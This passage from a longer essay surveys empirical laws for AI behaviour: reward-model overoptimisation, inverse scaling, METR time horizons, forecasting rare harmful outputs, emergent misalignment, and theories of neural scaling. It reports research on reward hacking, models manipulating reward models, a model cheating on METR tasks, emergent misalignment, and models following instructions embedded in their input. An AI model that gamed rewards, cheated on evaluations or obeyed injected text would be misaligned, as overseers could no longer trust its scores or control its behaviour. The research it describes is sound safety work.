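Here α and β are fitted constants, and d is the distance from the starting model. To find d, a researcher takes answers from the optimised model and calculates, for each one, the logarithm of its probability under that model divided by its probability under the starting model. The average of these logarithms is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and d is its square root. For best-of-n she can calculate it directly:

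d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The formula predicts that the gain will disappear when d is 5, but reaching that value would take about 200 billion answers per question.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it by running the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well. However, the extrapolation was shorter than the range of n suggests, because raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increases d by only 30 per cent, from 2.43 to 3.16. With the constants above, the gain would fall by only about 7 per cent over that range.

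The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the starting model. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. They left out two very small reward models that did little better than chance and didn't follow the trend.

Both formulas describe averages over many questions, and single questions can behave quite differently. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a true score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a true score of −0.34, and from 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, which had a true score of 0.55.

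### Later tests of the reward formulas

Later researchers found the same rise and fall under other conditions, but more than one formula often fits their data about equally well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They used three sizes of model and had GPT-4 judge the results. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

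Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the constants depend on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the highest achievable true reward grows with √(log M). They derived this from a simplified mathematical model and tested it with a judge of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the peak reward.

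But for the smallest reward model, plain log M accounted for 99.0 per cent of the variation, against 99.2 for the square root of log M, and plain log M fitted slightly better when some labels were wrong. Both curves give diminishing returns from extra comparisons, but the choice between them starts to matter in extrapolation. If both matched the data at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, plain log M would predict an improvement about 14 per cent larger at 300 million.

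These experiments all used a model as the judge, but Choi, Nam and Lee used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories (*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, 2026). They gave increasing weight to the items that a proxy, such as one rater or GPT-4o, scored highly, and checked how the average rating by other people changed. Their formula has one term proportional to d and one to d², like the best-of-n formula. They estimated its two constants from 30 per cent of the items and predicted the rest better than simpler rules did.

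Choi and colleagues checked this only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, but picking the better of two answers already gives 0.19. Many smooth curves would look like the sum of those two terms over such a short range, and the formula can't predict whether the ratings eventually fall. When they trained a model and scored it with a reward model, the gain was about half of what idealised reweighting gives at the same KL divergence.

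The fall in true reward also depends on the method. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) reproduced the setup with five reward models instead of one and used the lowest of the five scores. With best-of-n sampling, true reward no longer fell, at least up to n = 12,500, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty on the KL divergence to prevent the fall. Gao and colleagues had found that, with a single reward model, such a penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

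Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case in which the penalty would not help. If very large overestimates by the reward model are not rare enough, a chatbot can get an arbitrarily high score while doing no better than the starting model. The reward models they tested did not seem to have this problem, but future ones might. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating their laws, which may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

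### Tasks on which larger models do worse

In 2022 McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 tasks, after testing them on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Some of these models were private, so that contestants could not choose examples that happened to fool one company's models. They made a claim only about the direction of the trend, and nobody fitted coefficients to it.

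In the Memo Trap task, for example, the model must end the sentence "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models have memorised the proverb better and more often continue with "fonder". In Modus Tollens, the model must judge a simple logical argument. Small models nearly always correctly accepted it, while large ones nearly always rejected it. But the correct answer was the same for every question, so a slight preference for one word could move the score from 100 per cent to zero.

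In the Hindsight Neglect task, a language model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. Paying $50 for a 10 per cent chance of $100 is a bad bet, even if the person wins. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that in all the worked examples shown to the model, good bets win and bad bets lose. The model can therefore learn to judge a bet by its outcome, which gives the wrong answer in the test question.

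Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, repeated the tests on Google's PaLM models. The largest of these was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. As the models got larger, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, and rose throughout on one. The table shows results for four of the 11 tasks, including those for GPT-4.

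| Task | Models in the contest | Largest PaLM model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Worse with size | Trend reversed | Nearly all correct |
| Modus Tollens | From near 100% to near 0% | Trend reversed, but still below the smallest PaLM | Nearly all correct |
| Into the Unknown (choosing useful new information) | Worse with size, ending below chance | Still getting worse | Did well |
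| Memo Trap | Worse with size | Slight recovery, still below chance | Below chance and below every GPT-3 model |

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. Extending the trend from earlier models would have led a forecaster to expect GPT-4 to do badly on this task, but it did well. Expecting every such trend to reverse would also have been wrong, because GPT-4 did worse than its predecessors on Memo Trap.

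Wei and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which they did not test. A task may contain an easier task that resembles it. In one contest task the question was "A beagle is not a type of _____?", and a model that overlooks "not" answers "dog". Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier one and get the wrong answer, while large ones may manage the real task. The explanation fits many of the curves, but it doesn't give the size at which a model will start to improve. The evidence for each reversal is also weak, since there were only four PaLM models and the upturn often depends on the largest one.

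Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In another contest task, models had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. They improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, apparently because they had become good enough to follow the inserted instructions. Small changes in the prompt can also change the trend. When Wei and colleagues added a single worked example, the trends on the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling in PaLM became flat or U-shaped.

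*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems in ordinary benchmarks on which larger open models still do worse than smaller ones. They make up between 3.9 and 11.3 per cent of each benchmark. A search through many problems will find some such cases by chance, so the reported size of the effect is probably exaggerated, although the effect appears within several families of models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they use more compute to reason before answering.

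### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had models attempt the same tasks. They fitted an S-curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50 per cent, regardless of how long the model runs.

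Kwa and colleagues fitted two laws. The first relates a model's success to how long a task takes a person, and it gives the model's horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The second relates the horizons of successive leading models to their release dates. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and estimated that it was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They wrote that if the trend continued, within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

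The doubling time depends heavily on the starting date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the doubling times, using a working month of 167 hours.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to go from 110 minutes to a working month |
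|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 7 months | 3.3 times | 46 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 28 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 19 months |

A short window reflects recent progress better but includes fewer models, so a few unusual releases can change the result. If progress has sped up, no single exponential curve fits the whole period, and a forecaster has to judge whether the faster rate will last, because the fitted curve can't show that.

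Laws in calendar time are also harder to test. A researcher can test a law for training compute by training a model with more compute, but to test a law in calendar time she has to wait. The date has no effect on a model by itself, whereas time is part of the process in a creep test. The date stands in for everything developers changed over those years, including compute, data, training methods and spending. The trend can continue only while their combined effect keeps growing at a similar rate, and the formula contains none of them.

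The measurements become less certain for the most capable models. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR's estimate ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. At one doubling every 89 days, the trend would take more than a year to cover that nearly 25-fold difference.

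### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple law for the success rates behind METR's horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose that a long task consists of many steps and that a mistake at any of them can ruin the attempt. If the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human time, a model's success rate falls in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

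success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's half-life, which equals its 50 per cent horizon. From this one number, the formula predicts the horizon at any other success rate. For 80 per cent it gives

t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32h

The formula does not match METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. On METR's original tasks, the model's 50 per cent horizon was 289 minutes. Multiplying this by 0.32 gives an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The formula also predicts a success rate of about 94 per cent on 27-minute tasks, instead of 80 per cent. A user who wanted 80 per cent reliability and relied on the formula would give the model tasks more than three times too long.

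Ord has since given up the constant rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his new conclusion that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Other researchers had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which engineers also use for the lives of parts:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is less than 1, the rate falls over time. The same paper reports that Hamilton (2026) found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The model values would put Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon between about 44 and 82 minutes. This is closer to METR's 27 minutes but still too long, although METR's figure comes from an S-curve of a different form.

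*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that horizon data can't establish that a model with a κ below 1 becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that a model has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half, and that its failure rate is constant within each task. It then succeeds on 75 per cent of 10-minute tasks, 47 per cent of 100-minute tasks and 25 per cent of 1,000-minute tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is about 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon about 7, a ratio of 0.15. A researcher who fitted one curve to these results would wrongly conclude that the failure rate falls during a task.

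Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to run the same model many times on the same task and record when each attempt fails. If the failure rate really falls during a task, someone supervising a model can relax once the model is well into it. If the pattern comes from mixing easier and harder tasks, she should try to find out which kind she has.

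*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's results on 228 tasks, shows that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's 80 per cent horizon falls inside that range, so a smooth curve may be particularly unreliable there.

### Forecasting rare harmful answers

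A developer may test a model on a few thousand questions before release, while users later ask it hundreds of millions. An answer too rare to appear in the test could then appear every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting such answers.

They don't wait for a harmful answer to appear. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output, even if that probability is one in a billion. They then look at the questions with the highest probabilities and use extreme-value statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. (Metallurgists use it to estimate the size of the largest inclusion in a piece of steel.) The method assumes that, among the riskiest questions, the share with a probability above p follows

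share = c × (−log p)^k

where c and k come from the riskiest test questions. Since the riskiest of n questions belongs to a share of about 1/n, the formula also predicts how the highest probability grows with the number of questions.

Suppose that the riskiest of 100 test questions has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing the output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. Someone who asked the model each of the 1,000 questions once would almost certainly not see the output. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and under this law it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 questions should have a probability of about 10^(−4.5), and the riskiest of a million about 10^(−2.5), or one in 340.

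Jones and colleagues tested the method by leaving the riskier questions out of the fit and checking the forecasts against a larger set. They tried to predict the highest probability for any question, the share of questions above a dangerous threshold, and the overall risk. They report being able to predict how often questions would cross a threshold that none had crossed in the test. The probabilities for long outputs were very small, so in this part of the study they used the probability of revealing keywords instead.

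They compared their forecasts with those from a log-normal curve fitted to the probabilities. The log-normal curve moderately underestimated the highest probabilities, which led to extreme underestimates of how many questions would cross the threshold. Very few questions lie in this part of the curve, so a small shift in its position can change their number by a large factor. These errors are in the unsafe direction, and both curves may look equally good for ordinary questions.

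Jones and colleagues extrapolate much further into the tail than ASTM advises for fatigue tests. They can do this partly because they measure a probability for every question, whereas a fatigue test gives only one life per specimen. Their forecast still assumes that later questions come from the same population as the test questions. If users discover a new way of asking for dangerous information, the highest probability can rise in a way the fitted curve doesn't predict.

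### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, a behaviour that no fitted law had predicted. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples for a particular purpose. After fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, a model may also behave badly when it answers questions unrelated to that field. Emergent misalignment is distinct from an effect researchers already knew about, that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

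A developer who watched only the loss during fine-tuning would have seen the model learn its examples normally. As at Tacoma Narrows, the quantity she was measuring did not reveal the failure.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust and cites experiments on models of different families and sizes, including some that trained only a very small set of added parameters. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein to reproduce it in 12 open models. Only two, among the largest, became misaligned consistently across training runs with different random seeds. It also cites an experiment in which models trained on four different mixtures of text all showed the effect. The number of affected models therefore depends a good deal on which models and training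 examples researchers choose.

It also depends on details that seem unimportant. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover.

Scoring is another problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Some of the apparent misalignment may also be a general loss of ability. The paper therefore proposes measuring eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, before and after fine-tuning, and comparing each model with one fine-tuned on harmless examples. Until researchers agree on what to measure, they can hardly fit a law that others could test.

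Some regularities are found inside the models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that separately fine-tuned models have similar patterns of internal activity when they give misaligned answers, and that changing this activity changes their behaviour. In its own experiments, three of the five most important locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. The paper treats whether the models share locations as a separate question from whether those locations have the same effect on behaviour.

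Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closest to forecasting emergent misalignment. They recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning and found they could use it to predict how well aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. This could become an empirical correlation for the effect, but a developer would first have to fit the predictor to scores from models that have already gone through similar fine-tuning.

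## Does an explanation make a law safer to extend?

None of these behavioural laws has an accepted mechanism, and a developer might want one before she relies on a law outside the range of its data. Philosophers of science disagree about how much a mechanism would help her. Theories of neural scaling laws provide a recent test, because researchers fitted the laws first and are now trying to explain them.

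### Accurate laws and explanatory laws

In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argued that phenomenological laws can be true of real things, but the fundamental laws that explain them are not. One of her examples is Newton's law of gravitation, which gives the force between two masses. If the bodies also carry electric charge, the actual force is different. Adding "provided that no other forces act" makes the law true, but then it applies to almost nothing that exists.

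A spherical grain of silt 0.02 millimetres across sinks through a pond at a steady 0.36 millimetres per second, because buoyancy and drag balance its weight. A table of measured settling speeds describes this motion correctly, whereas the law of gravity alone would predict that the grain accelerates at nearly 10 metres per second every second.

In 1981 Lewis Creary objected to an earlier version of the argument. He held that the law of gravity describes one influence on a body, and that a separate rule for adding forces gives the combined effect. On his view the law is true even though no grain moves as it would under gravity alone.

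An explanation can make a law safer to extend, but only within the range where the explanation holds. Suppose an engineer has a table of sinking speeds for silt in water. By adding up weight, buoyancy and Stokes's drag, she can work out that a silt grain would sink a tenth as fast in a liquid of the same density and ten times the viscosity. But the same calculation predicts that a 2-millimetre grain will sink through water at 3.6 metres per second, when the real speed is about 0.3. Stokes's law doesn't apply to grains that large, so she needs the measured drag curve for them.

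Cartwright later argued that laws hold only where some stable, shielded arrangement produces them. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she used Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blowing about a city square, where no physicist can predict where it will land. Her view fits the practice of reactor engineers rather well, because they reproduce the arrangement by testing a near-copy of the fuel and so have less need to extend the law.

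### Intervening on a law

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), ties explanation to what happens when someone intervenes, changing one variable without affecting the outcome by any other route. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Pulling a spring further does increase the force, as the spring law predicts. The law fails if the spring stretches too far, but for Woodward it still explains what happens at smaller stretches, because a law can hold under a limited range of interventions and still explain within that range.

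By this standard, many empirical correlations explain something. Durand and Lesley changed the pitch of a propeller and measured the effect. Researchers can likewise choose a model's number of parameters and training tokens, so they can use a neural scaling law to predict the effect of choosing differently. METR's trend in calendar time does not support such predictions, because nobody can change a model's release date while keeping everything else the same.

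The definition also rules out interventions that seem to change only one variable but in fact change others. Kaplan and colleagues varied the number of tokens by reading losses partway through long runs, but the learning rate was still high at those points, which also raised the loss.

One objection to Woodward's account is that people learn a law's range of invariance from tests, so they can't use it to know what lies beyond those tests. The old rule for concrete beams held when the strength of the concrete changed but failed when the depth of the beams changed. Woodward could answer that his account helps engineers choose what to test next, which is whatever conditions they have so far held fixed. This is good advice, but it is a reason to collect more data rather than to trust an explanation.

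### Local facts

John Norton denies that any universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones. In his 2003 paper *A Material Theory of Induction*, he compared two arguments of the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all bismuth does. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all wax does. The first is good because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, while the second is bad because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

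A grade of steel is a little like wax, since batches of Grade 92 that met the same specification differed widely in long creep tests. Norton's view also explains why no single limit on extrapolation works everywhere. Creep specialists distrust extrapolation beyond three times the duration of their longest test, while Prandtl's pipe law was still accurate to about 3 per cent when extended tenfold. The difference comes from how steel and water behave, and no statistic of the fit would have revealed it.

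Critics reply that people learn local facts by induction too, so each fact needs another to support it. Norton has compared inductions to the stones of an arch, which hold one another up without any stone at the bottom. Even if that settles the philosophical problem, in practice somebody still has to know the relevant fact in time for engineers to use it. When ECCC first set a strength for Grade 91, it had few tests long enough to show how the steel changes with age.

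### Capacities and units

Mieke Boon's *Diagrammatic Models in the Engineering Sciences* puts knowledge of capacities and mechanisms before laws. A capacity is what something can bring about in suitable conditions; for example, viscosity can damp out small eddies. Her diagrammatic models include engineers' drawings of the regions in a flow.

Such a drawing can warn of a law's limits. Prandtl's picture of a pipe has a thin layer at the wall in which viscosity suppresses the eddies. In a smooth pipe 10 centimetres across, the layer is about 0.1 millimetres thick at a Reynolds number of 100,000, enough to cover the 0.045-millimetre bumps of commercial steel. By about 250,000 it is no thicker than the bumps. An engineer who knew this would expect the smooth-pipe law to fail in a steel pipe somewhere around there, even if all her measurements came from smooth pipes. (In real steel pipes the effect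 starts gradually and rather earlier, partly because the bumps vary in height.)

Boon's account describes what engineers do when they know the mechanism well enough to draw it. It fits boiling in a reactor less well, because engineers there rely on validation data instead.

Mark Lange argues in *Dimensional Explanations* (2009) that an argument from units can itself explain a law, without any mechanism. Take the time a planet needs to circle the sun. If it depends only on the planet's distance r, the sun's mass M and the gravitational constant G, then the only combination with the units of time is

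√(r³/GM)

so a planet four times as far away takes eight times as long. The argument also shows how little of the theory of gravity this result needs. It requires a constant with the units of G, and it would work for any law of motion that used the same three quantities.

The usual objection to dimensional explanations is that all the physics goes into choosing the list of quantities. Lange can accept this and count the completeness of the list as part of the explanation. But an explanation of this kind does little to make extrapolation safer. The drag coefficient of a sphere is nearly constant between Reynolds numbers of about 1,000 and 300,000. The units explain why, because if viscosity hardly affects the drag, the force has to be a fixed multiple of ρV²D². We can't tell from that argument that viscosity will matter again beyond that range.

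Dimensional arguments don't help explain neural scaling laws, because parameters and tokens are counts, which have no units to cancel. Researchers have therefore had to look for other explanations.

### The geometry of the data

The causes of scaling laws "remain poorly understood", according to the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which lists at least three rival explanations. One is based on the shape of the data. A photograph may have a million pixels, but photographs of one face differ mainly in a few respects, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light. They therefore lie near a manifold, a surface with few dimensions, inside a million-dimensional space.

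Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that this dimension, d, sets the exponent. The argument runs as follows for training data:

1. The examples are points scattered over the manifold. To halve the distance between neighbours, a developer needs 2^d times as many.
2. The model fills the gaps between examples with nearly straight pieces. Its error in a gap grows with the square of the distance.
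3. The loss grows roughly with the square of the error, and so with the fourth power of the distance.

The loss therefore falls as D^(−4/d), and a similar argument gives N^(−4/d) for parameters. Doubling the data halves the loss in four dimensions but lowers it by only 7 per cent in 40.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, tested this by having one network generate the data for another, which let them set the dimension, d. The exponents came close to 4/d. On standard collections of photographs the relation was "less clear", but adding noise to the images changed the exponent, while merging the 100 categories of one collection into broader ones did not. Both results fit the idea that the exponent depends on the images and not on the labels.

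The theory is hard to test on text because nobody knows the dimension of text independently. Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent of 0.095 implies about 42 dimensions, and the refitted 2022 exponent of 0.366 implies about 11. The two groups used different text, but much of the gap probably comes from their formulas, since only the later one includes a minimum loss. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) takes a fitted data exponent of 0.54 as evidence that its chemical data have a low dimension (about 7, if the 4 in the theory's formula is right). That may be true, but it isn't evidence for the theory, because the inference assumes the theory.

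This account gives no reason for the scaling to stop as long as the data vary smoothly at ever finer scales and the developer increases parameters and data together. If only one increases, the loss levels off at a value set by the other. Bahri and colleagues predicted that, for any smooth loss, the gap between the loss and this plateau shrinks as one over the amount of data or one over the width of the network, whichever is being increased. They found exponents very close to 1 across many networks and data sets. This is their best-confirmed result, but according to the 2024 survey it has limited relevance to language models, whose developers keep increasing both parameters and data.

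### Features that run out

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, built an artificial case simple enough to solve exactly. Their data have many hidden features whose importance falls as a power law, as word frequencies do. Each extra example lets the model learn about one more feature, and each extra parameter lets it store one more. The loss is the missing contribution of the features it has not learned.

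Suppose the importance of feature i is 1/i^1.5, and a model's loss is the total importance of the features it hasn't learned. After the model has learned the first n features, the loss is about 2/√n, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. The loss is 0.2 with 100 features learned and 0.02 with 10,000. Maloney and colleagues also found that the numbers of parameters and training examples should grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended for language models that same year.

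This account predicts most clearly where the power law ends. The law holds only while the hidden features far outnumber both the examples and the parameters. Once there are more examples or more parameters than features, performance levels off. But Maloney and colleagues don't know how many features natural text has, so a developer can't tell whether she is near that point. Their model is also linear, with fixed, randomly chosen features, whereas a language model learns its own.

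The theory requires a power law in the data, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* presents an apparent counterexample. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points, joined at random by about 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks contain a power law. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75, and a power law fitted the results far better than an exponential curve did.

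So a power law in the data isn't necessary, though it may still be what matters for language. Estimating the walks just by counting steps would already make the loss approach its minimum as 1/D, because sampling errors shrink at that rate. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced real text with simpler and simpler imitations, the exponent for model size changed steadily while the one for data stayed near 0.5, so at least the model-size exponent seems to depend on the text.

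### Superposition

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, look for the cause inside the model. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, where m is the model's width. A vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the width is at most a few thousand, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles and must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each token then weakly activates many others, and the resulting error depends on the square of the overlap. When many directions share m dimensions, this squared overlap is about 1/m, so the loss from imperfect representation should halve each time the width doubles.

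They tested the idea in a small artificial model in which they could control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the model dropped the rarer features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell as about 1/m for several quite different frequency patterns. The exponent rose above 1 only when a few features dominated, roughly when frequency fell faster than 1/i^1.5. Token frequencies fall as about 1/i, well inside the range where the loss falls as about 1/m. Engineers like this sort of application domain because a user can check it without training a large model.

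Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for four families of real models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for Hoffmann and colleagues' models. Both values are slightly below 1. The theory leaves out how well a model's layers process their input, which also affects the loss.

Liu and colleagues think scaling by width is approaching its limits because it is becoming inefficient. Doubling the width at the same depth takes about four times as many parameters. Their geometry also implies that the 1/m law can't hold once the width nears the number of features, because the directions then have room to separate. If the 50,000 tokens were the only features, the smallest possible squared overlap would be 10 per cent below 1/m at a width of 5,000 and half of 1/m at 25,000. The law's error there would favour the developer. But models probably represent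 many concepts besides single tokens, so the real limit may be much further away.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that generic mechanisms fix all the exponents:

L = a/D^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + E

Here ℓ is the number of layers, and a, b, c and E depend on the data and the design. They attribute the one-third to the function that turns a model's outputs into probabilities, and the 1/ℓ to layers that average out one another's errors. With the best shape and division of compute, the part of the loss above E should fall as C^(−1/6), or by about 32 per cent for ten times the compute. The refitted 2022 constants imply an exponent of 0.178, close to one sixth. In the formula, the loss changes little over a wide range around the best ratio of width to depth, which might also explain why Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape hardly matters.

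Liu and Gore call this a position paper and concede that the hypothesis needs more verification. If they are right, a developer who changes her data has to refit the coefficients but can keep the exponents. The number of steps should also limit training more than the supply of new text does, so reusing good data could lower the loss further.

### An exponent predicted from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It derives the exponent for training data from two measurable properties of the text, and the exponent differs from one text to another.

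The first property is how quickly words lose their connection with distance. The strongest correlation between two tokens that are n places apart falls as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, random noise has a size of about 1/√P. A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation stands out from the noise, so its useful horizon is

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second property is how much context helps. With n earlier tokens to go on, the remaining uncertainty about the next one falls towards its minimum as n^(−γ). Substituting the horizon for n gives

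excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon well, so that the horizon's length limits the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this assumption for short contexts and found that it held.

They tested the result on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Most of the models used the GPT-2 design and had 98 million parameters, with versions of 274 and 600 million for WikiText. They also trained LLaMA-style models on TinyStories. The predicted ranges in the table are plus or minus one standard error, and the measured ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

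| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 (0.172 to 0.198) | 0.141 (0.116 to 0.166) |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, all points used | 0.149 to 0.175 (12 points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (8 points) |

The match is impressive for a formula with no constant fitted to the loss curves. On TinyStories, the measured exponent drifts down as the fit includes more data, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect once the horizon approaches the model's maximum context length.

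The claim of "no free parameters" needs some qualification. They estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, because counting long phrases directly would take far too much text. For WikiText, the central value comes from only three points. The LLaMA-style results lined up best with a β of about 0.65, which would give an exponent of 0.25, but the loss curve itself agreed with 0.185. The uncertainties are also large enough that the theory only weakly predicts a difference between the two texts.

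Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents are well below Liu and Gore's one third. The two accounts may partly describe different situations, because Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited only by the amount of text, while Liu and Gore consider a single pass through plentiful text. The fits also differ. Cagnetta and colleagues seem to have fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes without subtracting a minimum loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this can make an exponent less than half its true size. Analysing one set of runs both ways could settle much of the disagreement.

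According to this theory, the scaling law ends when the horizon reaches the model's maximum context, and its exponent changes wherever the correlations start to fall at a different rate. In WikiText, that happens at a distance of about 32 tokens. The fitted laws don't predict such changes, but a researcher can find them by counting pairs of words before paying for a larger training run.

So far the experiments reach horizons of only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models read contexts of 100,000 or more. If β stayed at 0.88, ten thousand times as much text would lengthen the horizon about 190 times, to several thousand tokens. But that calculation assumes that the power law fitted to correlations in the text still holds at those distances, so the explanation replaces uncertainty about extrapolating the loss curve with uncertainty about extrapolating the correlations.

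### Trend lines in alignment

People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued over the same question, usually with less data. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, argued both sides in a series of posts in early 2022. He first argued that future systems would differ in kind from current ones, so researchers couldn't rely on current trends alone. Then, in *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far*, he argued that experimental findings often carry over, even across sudden changes in ability. He wanted researchers to use thought experiments about very capable systems as well as experiments on existing ones.

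The record of behavioural laws partly supports him. Over-optimisation reappeared with other training methods, although more than one formula fitted it. Several inverse scaling trends, however, reversed in larger models. A qualitative pattern seems to hold in more cases than the numbers attached to it, but sometimes the pattern fails too.

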